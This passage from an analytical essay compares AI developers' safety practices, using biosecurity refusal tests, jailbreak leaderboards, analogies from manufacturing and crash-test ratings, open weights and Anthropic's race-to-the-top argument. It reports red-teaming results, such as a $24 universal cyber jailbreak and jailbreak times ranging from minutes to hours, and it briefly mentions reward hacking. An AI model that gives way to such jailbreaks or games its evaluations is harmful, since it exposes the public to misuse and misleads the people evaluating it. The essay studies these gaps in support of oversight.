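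xAI is harder to classify. The company, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July after SpaceX acquired it, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, only a month after its previous flagship, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). By 1 September the biology software company LatchBio ranked the latest version of Grok 4.6 first on a test that mixes routine biology with disguised hazardous tasks. It had improved considerably on earlier versions of the same model. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) gives the figures: Grok refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model passed 50% on both.

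xAI, previously a laggard, had therefore taken the lead on one test within weeks, without making its model useless to biologists. But FAR.AI had found Grok 4.5 no better than Grok 4.3 outside biology, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the price of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. xAI evidently can build good safeguards quickly, so its weakness in other fields seems to reflect its priorities more than a lack of skill. The improvement may not last, since Grok 4.7 refused fewer of SecureBio's hazardous questions in November than in October.

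Careful developers also prioritize some risks over others. Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model's protections against biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to break its protections in other fields, a thirtyfold difference within the same product. The difference between providers' latest models was about tenfold, from 30 minutes to five hours.

Running FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on each new release would help to distinguish a lag from weak incentives. If the cause is a lag, fewer attacks should succeed over time in every field, including those that get little publicity. If it is weak incentives, developers should fix problems where outsiders are looking and neglect them once outsiders stop. Running the same attacks on Claude and GPT models from 2025 would show how many years behind the laggards are and whether the delay is growing. A more direct test would be for a leading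 developer to give a rival its best filter. If the rival left it switched off despite knowing that it worked and being able to run it cheaply, a lag could not be the reason.

### Gaps that lasted and gaps that closed

Large differences between firms are normal. In narrow American manufacturing industries, such as saw blade making, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically gets almost twice as much output from the same inputs as one at the 10th (Syverson 2012, *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*).

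Syverson reports that a plant's productivity advantage in one year predicts an advantage 60% to 80% as large the next year. At that rate, half of a lead disappears in roughly one and a half to three years. Productivity gaps across the industry stay just as wide, however, because other plants pull ahead or fall behind. The bottom of the industry is renewed here too, but by existing plants that fall behind as well as by new ones.

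By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's lead in the safety grades may not last. The four editions cover only 19 months, and even in an industry where leads fade as fast as they do in manufacturing, a leader would be expected to keep 45% to 70% of its advantage over that time.

Competition narrows productivity gaps in a way that doesn't carry over to safety. Syverson finds smaller productivity gaps where customers can easily switch suppliers, because inefficient plants have high costs and go out of business. A developer that skips safeguards has lower costs, so tougher competition may help it survive.

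Car crash protection shows that a hidden safety gap can close. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began crashing new cars into a barrier that covered 40% of their front and publishing the ratings. Many early models did badly, but within about 15 years nearly every new car earned the top rating. Federal rules on airbags and other equipment became stricter over the same period, so the ratings don't account for all of the improvement.

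A later test gives clearer evidence about ratings alone, because no federal rule required cars to pass it. In 2012 the institute began crashing cars into a barrier that covered only 25% of the front, on the driver's side. Only three of the first 11 models earned one of the top two ratings. Carmakers redesigned their cars, and most new models soon did well. But some carmakers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had top ratings for the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a top rating. The institute then began rating the passenger side as well, and carmakers improved it.

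Each new crash test revealed a gap, which carmakers then closed. The ratings worked, as hygiene grades did, because buyers wanted the quality being rated. Buyers of AI models probably care more about reward hacking than about jailbreak robustness, so the example gives more reason to expect developers to close gaps in reward hacking.

### Causes other than customers

A founder who cares about safety may pay for it even when G is less than F. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more weight on safety, and their beliefs explain the company's spending on jailbreak robustness more easily than customer demand does. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) describe a long dispute between researchers who think top executives shape a firm's fate and those who think habit and circumstance leave them little room. AI companies are young and often still run by their founders, so their leaders'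 beliefs probably matter more than in most industries. Meta's improvement after a change of leadership fits this view.

A safety gap that comes from founders' beliefs can last only while the more careful company can afford it. In the two-developer example, each firm's profit before investment falls from 0.5 to 0.125 per buyer when customers switch four times as easily. The founders then have a quarter as much profit to give up for safety. Intense competition could therefore narrow this part of the gap by lowering safety at the more careful company.

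Employees can widen the gap by choosing where to work. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If a developer's safety score were ten times the square root of its number of safety researchers, two developers with ten researchers each would both score about 32. If six researchers then moved from one to the other, the scores would become 40 and 20, opening a gap of 20 and lowering the average to 30. The average could rise instead if researchers achieve more in a large team. Such moves also encourage further moves, because safety researchers usually want colleagues who share their concerns.

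Corporate form is a weaker explanation. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called Anthropic's governance structure and OpenAI's original one promising, and they thought that companies without independent oversight couldn't resist cutting corners for profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is allowed to weigh a social purpose against profit. Anthropic also set up a trust to choose most of its board, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. But xAI was also a public benefit corporation until 2024, and the reviewers gave it a D- that year.

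Open weights can make a gap permanent even if every developer improves, because nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI points out in the *Security Stress Test* that anyone can use a working jailbreak on those copies indefinitely. As closed models improve, the gap between them and the worst model still in circulation grows. Old models become less attractive to attackers as newer ones overtake them, but they can still do any harm they could do at release.

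*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports that open-weight models fared worst overall in Gray Swan's tracker. The lack of outside filters explains part of this, but open-weight developers also differ in how hard they try to make their models safe. In F5 Labs' August results, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ranked fourth of 31 models on capability and 24th on security, while MiniMax-M3 ranked ninth on capability and tenth on security.

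### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a safety-minded company can improve the whole industry by competing in it. When one developer adopts a good practice, its rivals look careless until they do the same. Once they copy it, the first developer loses its advantage and has to find another improvement. Dario Amodei calls this a race to the top. In such a race, safety practices would keep improving across the industry, and the gap between developers would open with each new practice and partly close as rivals copied it.

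Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025. xAI published a draft the same month as Meta.

Pressure from rivals also seems to have affected safety reports. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break from what other major developers did (Fortune, 2025). xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, six weeks after the model. It describes safety tests and safeguards against weapons-related requests. The criticism may have prompted the card, although xAI also had European rules to consider, and the card mentions customers in the EU.

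Rivals may copy the form of a practice without the substance. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* compared four developers that all said they relied on safeguards against biological misuse. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust. Google DeepMind gave almost no detail, and xAI mentioned filters without explaining what they were or how well they worked. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's framework has no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

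Copying can also lower standards. Some developers' pledges to pause now depend on what competitors do, so a careless rival allows those developers to relax.

The theory works best for practices that outsiders can see. Anyone could notice that Grok 4 had no model card, but finding out how little it cost to jailbreak required a paid test. FAR.AI's leaderboard may lead developers to compete on jailbreak robustness too, at least those that care how they compare.

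Critics of Anthropic also object that building frontier models speeds up the race its leaders worry about. A strong new Claude model gives rivals a reason to release sooner, which leaves them less time for testing. Anthropic's strategy is justified only if the practices that rivals copy reduce risk by more than the added haste increases it. Anthropic has an interest in believing that they do, since this gives it a safety reason for running a profitable business.
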